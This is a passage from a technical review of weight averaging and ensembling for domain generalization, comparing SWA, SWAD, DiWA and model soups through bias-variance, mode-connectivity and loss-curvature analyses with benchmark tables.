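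SWAD's checkpoints come from one run and are highly correlated, so averaging them could leave much of the variance. Ramé and colleagues' prediction ensembles of 20 separate runs are a better test, because by the formula they should achieve 95% of the possible gain. They removed 17% of ERM's errors on PACS, 10% on OfficeHome and 5 to 6% on VLCS, TerraIncognita and DomainNet. These figures are only a rough guide to the variance, since they compare accuracy instead of squared error and use the selected ERM run instead of the average one. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the description of PACS and OfficeHome as having small bias and large variance, because most of the error on these datasets behaves like bias or shared variance.

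Within PACS, the gain does grow with the difficulty of the target. Ramé and colleagues compared their 60-run DiWA average with ERM, both with a random last layer. DiWA gained 0.5 points on photos (where ERM scored 97.7), 2.9 on art paintings (87.6), 3.6 on cartoons (80.1) and 7.1 on sketches (76.7). On DomainNet, the gains were smallest on the two hardest targets. The 20-run ensemble gained between 3.8 and 4.7 points on clipart, paintings, photos and sketches, but only 1.3 on infographics (where ERM scored 21.6) and 1.7 on quick drawings (13.8). This fits the earlier point that averaging does little for accuracy on images that most members get wrong.

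There is no clear trend across datasets. The next table compares the diversity shift measured by Ye and colleagues with the gains of three methods over ERM in the same group's runs.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | SWAD | Prediction ensemble, 20 runs | DiWA, 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
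| TerraIncognita | 0.92 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

The gains do not rise with the amount of covariate shift in any column, and DiWA's smallest gain is on the dataset with the largest shift, where bad runs pulled the average down. Four datasets are too few to settle the matter, especially since they also differ in number of classes and image quality, and Ye and colleagues warn that their measure of shift does not indicate how hard a dataset is. But if the amount of covariate shift mainly determined the gain, we would expect some sign of it here.

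The comparison with unshifted data is also inconsistent. When Arpit and colleagues tested the moving average without domain shift, it gained 2.4 points on PACS and 6.5 on OfficeHome. Ramé and colleagues ran the same method under domain shift and found gains of 2.4 and 2.9. The set-ups were not identical, but averaging apparently helped more on OfficeHome without a shift.

Results on ImageNet suggest the opposite. Cha and colleagues applied SWAD to ordinary ImageNet training and tested the model on several altered versions of the dataset. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 77.0% on the standard test set, from 36.7% to 38.8% on ImageNet-R, and from 8.7% to 11.8% on the background challenge, which places objects in front of misleading backgrounds. SWAD removed about 2% of the errors on the standard test set and over 3% on each of the other two. The variance account predicts little benefit on those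 two, because the background challenge directly targets a spurious feature and ImageNet-R, by Ye and colleagues' estimates, has mostly correlation shift. Either the shift estimate for ImageNet-R is wrong, or averaging can help somewhat under correlation shift when the members do not all rely on the same misleading feature.

*Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) reviews several studies of prediction ensembles from other fields. Random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, lost less accuracy under covariate shift than single learners on a range of two-dimensional datasets. Ensembles of Bayesian models beat single models at several levels of image corruption, whether or not the models had adapted to the target data. Ensembling also improved every model tested on losses from loan defaults when the models were trained on historical data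 and tested on recent data. Flatness cannot explain the random forests' advantage, because a random forest has no averaged weights and does not sit in a flat region of a loss surface. The cancellation of errors that differ between trees can explain it, and a weight average can benefit in the same way as long as it behaves like an ensemble of its members.

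## When averaged weights match averaged predictions

A weight average gets the benefits of an ensemble only if its output is close to the mean of its members' outputs. The first-order expansion guarantees this when the members' weights are very close together. However, separate fine-tuning runs end some distance apart, and the expansion does not show how far apart the members can be before the match fails.

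Averaged weights can completely fail to match averaged predictions. Take a network with two weights, $a$ and $b$, and output $abx$. Ensemble members with weights $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both output $x$, so their averaged prediction is also $x$, but their averaged weights are $(0,0)$, which output zero. Members with weights $(1,1.2)$ and $(1.2,1)$ both output $1.2x$, and their averaged weights output $1.21x$. The mean of several sets of weights is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them, regardless of the loss. Lee and Ngo (2025), in *On Defining Neural Averaging*, show that computing the mean amounts to gradient descent on this squared distance. They argue that the result will be poor when the members come from separate regions of the loss surface.

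### Linear mode connectivity

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested whether two networks share a region by measuring the error along the straight line between their weights. The error barrier is the highest error on that line minus the mean error of the two endpoints:

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\mathcal E\big((1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1\big)-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal E(\theta_0)+\mathcal E(\theta_1)\big).$$

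Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is about zero, which in practice meant below two percentage points.

"Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" trained two copies of a randomly initialized network on the same data with the same hyperparameters, changing only the batch order and the random image augmentations. For a small MNIST network, error barely rose along the straight line between the two copies' trained weights. For four larger networks, including a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, error along that line rose to the level of random guessing.

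They then trained one network before copying it. The barrier disappeared when they copied a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 after 3% of training, or the ResNet-50 after 20%. Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, so for two of the networks they repeated the test with a full-length training run after the split, and the barriers were the same. The copies therefore end up in one region because of the shared early training, not because they train separately for less time.

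Runs fine-tuned from one pretrained network share a very long early phase of training. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found no barrier between networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but found barriers between networks trained from random weights. When they extended the line between two fine-tuned networks beyond its endpoints, they found that the networks lay close to the edge of the low-error region, as the checkpoints of Izmailov and colleagues did.

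Their DomainNet experiment is the most relevant to the averaging debate. They fine-tuned networks on single domains, such as quick drawings or photos, and tested mixtures of two networks' weights, in some cases on a domain that neither had trained on. Mixtures near the midpoint were more accurate than either network alone. This suggests that networks fine-tuned on different domains can still share a region.

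The result is less clean for language. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that fine-tuning one pretrained model on text classification tasks can lead to a few regions rather than one. Networks in the same region tended to generalize in the same way under domain shift. This complicates the variance account, because the runs that behave most differently on the target domain, whose errors should cancel best, may be the ones separated by a loss barrier.

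Connectivity is a weaker condition than locality. It implies that the averaged network has low error, but not that its outputs equal the ensemble's. For DiWA, Ramé and colleagues knowingly relax locality to connectivity and test experimentally whether the outputs still match.

### Diversity and averageability

The main check uses OfficeHome with "Art" as the target. Under DiWA's normal conditions, all runs start from the same last layer and draw their hyperparameters from mild ranges: a learning rate of 1, 3 or 5 × 10⁻⁵, a batch size of 32 and weight decay of at most 10⁻⁴. The experiment then breaks each condition in turn. The extreme ranges are DomainBed's original ranges, with learning rates up to about 3 × 10⁻⁴, batch sizes from 8 to 45 and weight decay up to 10⁻². The table gives accuracy in percent on Art.

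| Last layer at the start | Hyperparameters | Averaged weights, 20 runs | Ensemble, 20 runs | Averaged weights, 60 runs | Ensemble, 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Mild | 67.3 | 66.1 | 67.7 | 66.5 |
| Different | Mild | 65.0 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| Shared | Extreme | 56.6 | 64.3 | 59.5 | 64.7 |

For comparison, the single run that validation selects under the normal conditions scores 62.9. The standard deviations over the three data splits are between 0.1 and 0.9, so the two methods differ by much more than this variation.

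Different last layers make the runs more diverse. This raised the 20-run ensemble by 1.4 points and lowered the weight average by 2.3. The weight average probably fell because each run adapts its features to its own last layer, as in the $abx$ example, so the mean of the features no longer fits the mean of the last layers. With extreme hyperparameters, both methods got worse because many individual runs were worse. The ensemble lost 1.8 points, while the weight average lost 10.7 and fell far below a single ordinary run.

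There is a trade-off between diversity and averageability. More varied members lower the covariance term in Proposition 1, but they usually lie further apart, which makes the locality term larger. Ramé and colleagues also observed the trade-off in pairs of runs whose learning rates they drew from the extreme range. The further apart the two learning rates were, the more the runs' errors differed and the further the weight average fell below the ensemble.

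Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, found a similar pattern on ImageNet when they compared the weight average and the ensemble for random pairs of fine-tuned CLIP networks. At small learning rates, the two methods had similar accuracy, but neither did very well. Both did well at moderate rates. At high rates, the ensemble beat the average, though both were worse than at moderate rates. The gain from averaging a pair also grew with the angle between the two networks' displacements from the pretrained weights. Varying the seed, the learning rate or the augmentation increased this angle, so more variety also helps the weight average where the two methods perform similarly.

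Ramé and colleagues averaged the weights of runs trained with three objectives: ERM, CORAL, and a version of Mixup that blends images from different domains. On Art, the average across all three scored 68.4, while averages within one objective scored between 67.3 and 67.8. Training with different objectives, at least these three, evidently does not push the runs out of the shared region.

A better starting point also makes averaging safer. The next table compares the uniform weight average with the ensemble for 20 runs on all five datasets, with the last layer initialized either randomly or from a linear probe. All runs for a given dataset share the same initialization.

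| Dataset | Random: ensemble | Random: averaged weights | Linear probe: ensemble | Linear probe: averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 88.7 |
| VLCS | 78.7 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 78.4 |
| OfficeHome | 70.5 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 51.0 | 48.9 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| DomainNet | 47.4 | 46.1 | 47.0 | 47.4 |
| Mean | 67.1 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 67.6 |

When fine-tuning starts from a random last layer, the weight average is less accurate than the ensemble on TerraIncognita and DomainNet. Starting from a linear probe instead makes it more accurate than the ensemble on both, and on four of the five datasets overall. The linear probe keeps the fine-tuned weights closer to their starting point, and so to each other, which should shrink the locality term. It raised the mean accuracy of the weight average by 0.8 points but barely changed that of the ensemble, probably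 because lower diversity offset its members' gains in accuracy.

### Why averaged weights can beat the ensemble

The weight average beat the ensemble by 1.2 points on Art and by smaller margins on most of the other datasets. Ramé and colleagues saw the same slight but consistent advantage on OfficeHome and PACS for sets of two to nine networks. This advantage would be unexpected if averaging weights only approximated averaging predictions, because the weight average should then at best match the ensemble.

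Wortsman and colleagues found that the advantage of averaging weights over averaging predictions depends on the test data. They fine-tuned 72 CLIP networks on ImageNet with random hyperparameters and tested them on ImageNet and on five shifted versions of it, such as sketches and unusual photographs.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network on ImageNet | 80.38 | 47.83 |
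| Uniform weight average | 79.97 | 51.45 |
| Ensemble | 81.19 | 50.77 |
| Greedy weight average | 81.03 | 50.75 |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.90 | 49.44 |

The ensembles are more accurate than the weight averages on ImageNet but less accurate on the shifted data. With ViT-G, a much larger model, the greedy average and the greedy ensemble tied on ImageNet at 90.9%, but the average was again better on the shifted sets, by 0.7 points.

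To explain such differences, they derived an expression for two members. Let $\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta_1$ be the weights at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from one member to the other, let $\mathcal L^{\text{soup}}_\alpha$ be the expected cross-entropy loss of the network with these weights, and let $\mathcal L^{\text{ens}}_\alpha$ be the loss of the ensemble that mixes the members' logits in the same proportions. Then

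$$\mathcal L^{\text{soup}}_\alpha-\mathcal L^{\text{ens}}_\alpha\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2}{d\alpha^2}\mathcal L^{\text{soup}}_\alpha+\beta^2\,\mathbb E_x\operatorname{Var}_{Y\sim p(x)}\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\right).$$

A negative value means the averaged weights have the lower loss. The number $\beta$ rescales the logits so that the network's confidence matches its accuracy. $\Delta f(x)$ is the difference between the two members' logits, and $p(x)$ contains the averaged network's predicted class probabilities.

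In the derivation, as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the averaged network's logits follow a curve $g(\alpha)$, while the ensemble's logits follow the straight line between the same endpoints. If the curve is nearly a parabola, the line lies above it by about $\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}g''$. Multiplying this gap by the slope of the loss with respect to the logits gives the difference in loss between the two methods. The slope times $g''$ is also one part of the total curvature of the loss as $\alpha$ varies. The other part comes from the curvature of cross-entropy in the logits, and it equals the variance term in the expression. Subtracting the variance term from the total curvature leaves the part due to the curvature of the network's outputs. If the outputs were exactly linear in the weights, the total curvature would equal the variance term, and the two methods would have the same loss.

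The same approximation gives each method's gain, meaning how far its loss falls below the members' mean loss. At the midpoint, the gain is one eighth of the curvature term for the averaged weights and one eighth of the variance term for the ensemble. Suppose the curvature of the loss along the line is 0.2, there are two classes, and the two members' logit gaps between the classes differ by 2. If the averaged network gives one class a probability of 0.9, the variance term is $0.9\times0.1\times2^2=0.36$ with $\beta=1$, so the averaged weights gain 0.025 and the ensemble gains 0.045. If the probability is 0.99, the variance term falls to about 0.04. The averaged weights still gain 0.025, but the ensemble gains only 0.005.

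The variance term is therefore small when the members agree or when the averaged network is confident, and in the second case the weight average can easily outperform the averaged predictions. Wortsman and colleagues checked the expression on pairs with various learning rates, augmentations, seeds and mixing proportions. Its predictions correlated strongly with the true differences in loss and in error, and usually had the right sign. The exception was the highest learning rate, 10⁻⁴, where the networks lie far from the pretrained weights and the approximation should not hold.

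This does not fully explain the results under domain shift. Networks tend to disagree more on unfamiliar images and should be less confident about them, and both effects raise the variance term, which helps the ensemble. For the averaged weights to outperform the ensemble on shifted data, the curvature along the line has to rise even more. That is possible, but confirming it requires measuring the curvature on the target data. Ramé and colleagues point to this expression as an initial explanation of their results and leave the full analysis to later work.

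The two methods also differ in calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues tested 20 networks that differed only in their random seed and found that the ensemble improved calibration but the weight average did not. If the two had the same outputs, they would be equally well calibrated.

### Curvature inside the locality term

Proposition 1 of Ramé and colleagues gives the locality term only as $O(\bar\Delta^2)$, with no sign and no constant. For two members and cross-entropy, the expression in *Model soups* supplies both. Let $\Delta$ be the distance from each member to their average, and $h$ the curvature of the loss per unit of distance along the line between them. The midpoint difference between the two methods is then

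$$-\tfrac12h\Delta^2+\tfrac18\beta^2\,\mathbb E_x\operatorname{Var}\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big].$$

The first part, $\frac12h\Delta^2$, is the height of a parabola at distance $\Delta$ from its lowest point, so it measures how far above the bottom of the basin the members sit. The variance account therefore also depends on curvature, through the term that was supposed to be a small correction.

This does not make the flatness account right, because the curvature $h$ differs from the flatness in the bound of Cha and colleagues in three ways. First, the robust empirical loss depends on the worst direction among millions, while $h$ describes only the line between the members. Second, the robust loss is computed on the source training data, while $h$ is computed on whatever data the comparison uses, which under domain shift means the target data. Third, low curvature is good in the bound, but in the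 expression, for a given distance and variance term, higher curvature between the members means a larger gain for the averaged weights, both over the members and relative to the ensemble.

If the loss is a perfect parabola, as in the formula of Ballas and Diou, its curvature is the same everywhere, so the averaged model has a lower loss than its members but is no flatter. The flatness and variance-reduction accounts agree more closely if the basin has a flat floor and steep walls, with the members on the walls, which is roughly what the plots of Izmailov and colleagues show. The average is then both lower and flatter than its members. But the curvature at the average is almost zero, although the members lie far above it. The formula assumes a nearly constant curvature, so it would understate the gain. Separating the two accounts would require measuring the target loss along the lines between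 members, but the sharpness measurements in the debate mostly average over random directions or sum the curvature over all directions.

### Where the match breaks down

Networks pretrained separately from random weights are the clearest case in which an ensemble works and weight averaging should not. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained sets of 300-million-parameter language models on the same 200 million tokens of web text, changing the initial weights and the data order. Averaging the logits of $M$ models lowered the loss, and the gap to its limiting value shrank roughly as $1/M$, as the $(\text{var}-\text{cov})/M$ term in the decomposition predicts. An ensemble of three already had a lower loss than 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. But these models share no training phase, and experiments by Frankle and colleagues and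 by Neyshabur and colleagues suggest large barriers between them. To get one network out of the ensemble, Kim and colleagues used distillation, training a new model to imitate the ensemble's outputs. A model distilled from an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

Removing the barrier between two networks is not enough to make averaging their weights equivalent to averaging their predictions. Reordering the units in a layer, together with their weights, leaves a network's output unchanged, so two separately trained networks may look further apart than they are. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible, then tested networks along the line between the two sets of weights. Across 50 pairs of very wide ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose by 0.18 points about a tenth of the way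 from either network and fell again toward the midpoint.

With the mixing proportions chosen on validation data, a single network scored 94.95, the best mixture of weights 95.16 and the best mixture of logits 95.79, so mixing weights gave about a quarter of the ensemble's gain. This small gain does not seem to come from cancelling errors. For each pair, the mixture corrected about 60 test images that the nearer network had got wrong. The other network in the pair classified 41 of these correctly, but an unrelated third network classified 39 correctly. Moving the same distance in a random direction gave no gain, so the direction toward another trained network matters. Kiss and colleagues suggest that moving in this direction acts as an informed kind of regularization. Their test had no domain shift and no shared pretraining, so it does not contradict the results for DiWA. It does show that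 the average of two networks may not behave like their ensemble, even when a low-loss line connects them.

Long training can also weaken the match. When Kozodoi and colleagues trained language models on five different tasks, the loss barrier between pairs of models grew steadily with training time, while the accuracy of the plain average fell. The barrier stayed below 0.35 even at five times the best training length, and they conclude that the models remained in one region and that the merging method was the limiting factor. But a barrier of 0.35 is not negligible. In the usual cross-entropy units, a rise of that size means that the model gives the correct next token about 30% less probability on average. Their five merging methods do not include a prediction ensemble. If an ensemble stayed accurate while the plain average got worse, that would point to a failure of locality. If both got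 worse at the same rate, that would point to their proposed explanation, rising variance and covariance.

Even when the members are well connected, the midpoint of their weights may not be the best point. In *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging*, Buades and Lisani (2026) started from a pretrained CLIP model and two networks fine-tuned from it on ImageNet. They tried moving each fine-tuned network, and the average of the two, toward or away from the pretrained weights, and kept any move that raised validation accuracy. The last column of the table is the mean over three shifted test sets.

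| Network | ImageNet | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 63.3 | 47.2 |
| Better of the two fine-tuned networks | 78.4 | 41.9 |
| Plain average of the two | 79.0 | 43.6 |
| Search using ImageNet validation images | 79.5 | 47.5 |
| Search using ImageNet-Sketch validation images | 77.2 | 51.9 |

The method in the last row uses labelled images from one of the shifted datasets to choose the weights, which DomainBed's rules forbid. The method in the row above does not, and it still beats the plain average by almost four points under shift. Fine-tuning had made the network worse on shifted data, and averaging two runs recovered only part of the lost performance. Averaging cancels the movement that differs between the two runs but keeps the movement they share, which belongs to the bias or the covariance in the decomposition. Moving the weights back toward their pretrained values reduces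 this shared movement directly.

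## Why checkpoints of a single run give most of the gain

In Ramé and colleagues' experiments, averaging checkpoints within one run gave most of the improvement. The decomposition implies that this kind of averaging should help little, because checkpoints from one run share their data, pretrained weights, hyperparameters and most of their updates, and so should make similar mistakes. For this reason, Ramé and colleagues designed DiWA to average separate runs. The table shows mean accuracy over the five datasets.

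| Last layer at the start | ERM | Moving average, one run | DiWA, 20 runs | Share of DiWA's gain that one run gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 64.6 | 66.6 | 66.8 | 91% |
| Linear probe | 65.6 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 75% |

The extra gain from using separate runs varies by dataset. With a linear probe, it is 0.9 points on PACS, 0.8 on DomainNet, 0.6 on OfficeHome, and about zero on VLCS and TerraIncognita. It is larger on OfficeHome's "Art" domain, where ERM scored 62.9, the moving average 65.0 and DiWA 67.3. The moving average, which uses a single run, therefore gave about half of DiWA's gain over ERM. When the runs used the CORAL objective on Art, the moving average gave no gain (64.4 with and without it), while DiWA reached 67.7.

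DiWA's members are single checkpoints, so these figures do not show the gain from averaging within each run before combining runs. Arpit and colleagues tested this with an "ensemble of averages", which averages the predictions of six moving-average networks from separate runs.

| Backbone | ERM | Ensemble of 6 ordinary networks | Moving average, one run | Ensemble of 6 moving averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
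| ResNet-50 | 64.0 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 68.0 |
| ResNeXt-50, pretrained on 1 billion images | 67.7 | 71.1 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| RegNetY-16GF, pretrained on 3.6 billion images | 70.6 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 76.6 |

With the two backbones pretrained on more data, one averaged run beat six ordinary runs combined. With all three backbones, combining several averaged runs beat both a single averaged run and a combination of ordinary runs, so averaging within a run and combining runs remove partly different errors.

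A rough calculation suggests that weight averaging does more than cancel errors. If some of the removable error varies within a run and the rest varies only between runs, a moving average removes the within-run part. An ensemble of six moving averages also removes five sixths of the between-run part, and an ensemble of six ordinary networks removes five sixths of both. The gains of the two methods that use moving averages imply that the ordinary ensemble should gain 3.6, 4.4 and 5.2 points on the three backbones, but it gained 2.8, 3.4 and 4.1. Accuracy points do not add up as neatly as squared errors, but the shortfall is about a point each time. Averaging weights along a run therefore seems to help in a way that averaging predictions across runs does not.

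### The average as the centre of a low-loss region

The flatness account easily explains the table. If a single run moves around a low-loss region, averaging its checkpoints is enough to locate the centre, and further runs add little.

Izmailov and colleagues supported this picture with two measurements besides their loss-surface plots. They moved away from the averaged weights and from the ordinary SGD weights in ten random directions, and loss and error rose much more slowly around the average. They also measured loss and error along the straight line between the two solutions. The SGD weights lay near the edge of a wide flat region, close to a steep rise, and their test error was about 1.5 points higher than the average's.

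The asymmetry can explain why the average has a slightly higher training loss but a lower test error. Suppose the loss rises with slope 5 to the left of its minimum and slope 1 to the right. If the test surface is shifted by 0.1, left or right with equal probability, a network at the training minimum has an average test loss of 0.3. A network 0.1 to the right has a training loss of 0.1 instead of zero, but its average test loss is also 0.1. A run that moves around such a valley spends more time on the gentle side, so the mean of its checkpoints tends to lie there too.

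The loss-surface plots are weaker evidence than they look, because an ordinary bowl-shaped loss surface with noisy checkpoints would give much the same picture. Cha and colleagues drew each PACS plot through the weights at steps 2,500, 3,500 and 4,500 of one run, about 12 epochs apart, and marked their average. Izmailov and colleagues note that, under simplifying assumptions, SGD with a constant learning rate samples weights from a Gaussian distribution centred on the minimum. In many dimensions, these samples almost never land near the centre. If each of 23 million weights is off by a random amount of about 0.001, the whole vector is about 4.8 from the minimum, and the mean of ten independent samples is about 1.5 from it.

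Three checkpoints scattered around a minimum by random noise are nearly equally far from it, in nearly perpendicular directions. A plot of the loss on the plane through them therefore shows all three at about the same height, with the lowest point at their average, even when the curvature is the same everywhere. A random displacement of the target surface would barely show in the plot, because almost all of it would lie outside the plane. Such plots can't distinguish a checkpoint at the edge of a flat region from one that noise has pushed up the side of a bowl.

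The training losses reported by Izmailov and colleagues help separate the effect of flatness from that of variance reduction. If averaging only removed noise around the training minimum, the averaged network should have a lower training loss than an SGD network whose learning rate had decayed. Its training loss was higher, so some of the gain in their experiments must come from the shape of the loss surface.

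### The average as a way to remove noise

In 1988, Ruppert proposed averaging the weights visited by a noisy optimizer, and Polyak and Juditsky proved in 1992 that, on convex problems, this reaches the best possible convergence rate for a stochastic gradient method. Each SGD update uses a small random batch of data, so its gradient differs from the gradient on the full training set. With a constant learning rate, the weights keep moving around the minimum, while their running mean converges.

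Averaging checkpoints from a single run can greatly improve accuracy. Izmailov and colleagues trained a wide residual network from random weights on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs at a fixed learning rate. The checkpoints they averaged each scored about 65%, and their average scored 81.7%, slightly above the 80.8% from ordinary training with a decaying learning rate.

The sliding parabola, a bowl with a single weight, separates noise removal from flatness once the checkpoints are noisy. The source loss is $\frac12hx^2$, and the target loss is the same parabola with its minimum at a distance $d$. The checkpoints scatter around the source minimum with standard deviation $s$. The average of $M$ independent checkpoints has variance $s^2/M$, so its expected target loss above the target minimum is

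$$\frac h2\left(d^2+\frac{s^2}{M}\right).$$

If any two checkpoints have correlation $\rho$, then $s^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$ replaces $s^2/M$. The table uses $d=s=0.5$.

| Case | Curvature | Excess target loss |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 4 | 1.00 |
| Average of 10 independent checkpoints | 4 | 0.55 |
| Average of 10 checkpoints with correlation 0.8 | 4 | 0.91 |
| One checkpoint in a flatter bowl | 2 | 0.50 |

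Averaging ten independent checkpoints nearly halves the excess loss, even though the average cannot move to a flatter part of the bowl. Averaging cannot reduce the excess loss below 0.50, the part that the shift $d$ causes. Halving the curvature reduces both the loss from the shift and the loss from the noise.

The relevant correlation here is the similarity of two checkpoints beyond what all runs on the same data share, because averaging over separate runs cannot remove the shared mistakes either. A correlation of 0.8 would be hard to reconcile with the DiWA results, since even unlimited checkpoints would only reduce the loss to 0.90. If accuracy behaved like loss in this example, the gains in the first table would imply a correlation of about 0.3 with a linear probe and 0.15 with a random last layer.

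This explanation also relies on variance, but it differs from the one that motivated DiWA. Averaging checkpoints cancels variance that comes mostly from movement within a run. The decomposition applies to a single run only if its checkpoints are numbered in random order, which also counts steady progress as variance.

In a perfect bowl, the mean rise in loss over random directions is the same at every point, so removing noise alone would not change this measure of flatness. Cha and colleagues found that SWAD's solution was flatter than ERM's by this measure in every PACS test, which is evidence that averaging does reach flatter regions in real networks.

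A worst-case measure, like the robust loss in their theorem, would be less informative because it makes a checkpoint on a slope seem sharper than the minimum even when the curvature is the same. With curvature 4 and radius 0.1, the loss rises by up to 0.22 around a checkpoint 0.5 from the minimum, but by only 0.02 around the minimum.

### How curvature and the learning rate set the noise

The last row of the table keeps the spread $s$ fixed while the curvature halves, which is not what SGD would do. In the bowl, an SGD update with learning rate $\eta$ is

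$$x_{t+1}=(1-\eta h)\,x_t-\eta\,\xi_t,$$

where the gradient noise $\xi_t$ has variance $\sigma^2$, which is smaller for larger batches. Once the spread has stopped changing, the variance is the same on both sides, which gives

$$s^2=\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{h(2-\eta h)}\approx\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2h}.$$

With fixed gradient noise $\sigma^2$, the weights wander further around a flatter minimum. Halving the curvature doubles $s^2$ from 0.25 to 0.5, so the excess loss of one checkpoint is 0.75. If $\sigma^2$ also shrank in proportion to the curvature, $s^2$ would stay the same and the excess loss would be 0.50. The loss that noise adds at the source minimum, $\frac12hs^2\approx\frac14\eta\sigma^2$, does not depend on curvature when $\sigma^2$ is fixed.

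Curvature also determines how quickly checkpoints become independent. Along a direction with curvature $h$, two checkpoints $k$ steps apart have correlation $(1-\eta h)^k$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 4, the correlation after 100 steps is 0.02. With a curvature of 0.04 it is 0.96, so an average must span thousands of steps to cancel much noise in that direction, and saving more checkpoints within the same short window does not help.

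Under domain shift, a direction that is flat for the source may be steep for the target. If the curvatures are $h_S$ and $h_T$, noise adds about $\frac14\eta\sigma^2\,h_T/h_S$ to the target loss. Noise that hardly affects source accuracy can then cause large errors on the target, so averaging helps more under shift than without it. In this case, a flatter source surface makes a single checkpoint worse on the target. This would fit the finding that networks with equal source accuracy often behave differently under shift.

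Nitanda, Kikuchi and colleagues (2024), in *Why is parameter averaging beneficial in SGD?*, connect noise with flatness more formally. They follow the point $v$ that an exact gradient step would reach from the current weights, and show that SGD on a loss $f$ then roughly minimizes a smoothed loss

$$F(v)=\mathbb E\,[f(v-\eta\xi)]=f(v)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\nabla^2f(v)\,\mathbb E[\xi\xi^\top]\big)+O(\eta^3).$$

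The extra term penalizes curvature in the directions of the noise, and a larger learning rate strengthens the penalty. If the loss is exactly quadratic and the noise is constant, the penalty is the same everywhere, so it doesn't affect where SGD goes. When the curvature varies, the penalty steers SGD away from narrow minima.

SGD with a large learning rate is still noisy, so single checkpoints stay some distance from the minimum of the smoothed loss $F$. Nitanda and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the average gets much closer. In one example, the loss is a bowl with a narrow dip away from its bottom, where SGD could get stuck if noise didn't smooth the dip away. If checkpoints are typically a distance $D$ from the minimum of $F$, the average ends within $\frac89D^2$ of it, which is 0.08 for $D=0.3$.

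In another example, a small bump in the middle of the bowl creates a minimum on each side. The average converges to a point near the top of the bump, where the training loss is higher than at either minimum. This matches the slightly higher training loss that Izmailov and colleagues measured for SWA.

In this theory, noise from the learning rate moves SGD into a flat region, and averaging then removes the noise. Averaging therefore makes it possible to use a learning rate that would be too high for a single checkpoint. On CIFAR images, averaging gave high test accuracy at learning rates where SGD was unstable. The theory covers plain SGD and assumes that the smoothed loss slopes toward a single minimum everywhere. DomainBed runs use Adam, so the result applies to them only by analogy.

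### Experiments on noise along a run

Arpit and colleagues plotted source and target accuracy during training on TerraIncognita, with one camera location as the target. Source accuracy was fairly steady, while target accuracy swung widely between evaluations. Target accuracy was much steadier for the moving average of the same runs. An ensemble of six ordinary networks, evaluated every 300 steps, was still unstable, and an ensemble of six moving averages was more stable. We would expect this if noise moves the weights in directions that matter more for the target than for the source. Averaging six members leaves a sixth of the variance from independent noise, whereas a moving average can combine thousands of steps.

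They also checked whether the moving average behaves like an ensemble of its own checkpoints. In the expansion around the averaged weights, the second-order terms were close to zero, while the outputs varied much more widely.

Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues found a link between the gain from averaging and how far the weights travel in *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* (2018). They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labelled and 46,000 unlabelled images, using a loss that penalizes changes in prediction when the image or the weights change slightly. This loss kept the updates large until the end of training. Between epochs 170 and 180, the predicted label changed on 7.1% and 6.1% of test images for two such methods, compared with 3.9% for ordinary supervised training.

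Averaging random pairs of checkpoints from a single run helped more when the checkpoints were further apart, and the gains were larger for the two methods with the larger updates. Averaging the weights of a pair lowered the error by 1.2 ± 0.2 points, while averaging their predictions lowered it by 0.9 ± 0.2 points.

Flatness also had a role in these results. The error surface along the line between two checkpoints was much wider for the two semi-supervised methods than for supervised training, but the widths were similar in random directions. A loss that is flat along the training path lets the weights travel further, which leaves more variation for averaging to cancel. Athiwaratkun and colleagues used this result to design a version of SWA that also averages checkpoints from the high-learning-rate part of each cycle. These checkpoints were individually worse, but including them made the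 average improve faster.

Guo, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Stochastic Weight Averaging Revisited*, separated the effect of SWA's high learning rate from that of averaging. They removed momentum and weight decay and ran SWA after SGD had converged on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Neither the high rate nor the averaging clearly helped. When they instead stopped SGD after only 30 epochs, the high rate gave much better checkpoints, and averaging improved the results further. On ImageNet, averaging helped with every network except VGG16.

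SWA also did not reliably help outside image classification. On MUTAG, a small dataset of molecules represented as graphs, replacing the last 30 of 300 epochs of Adam with SWA lowered accuracy from 89% to 84%. On a paraphrase-detection task, SWA changed accuracy from 87.98% to 87.50%.

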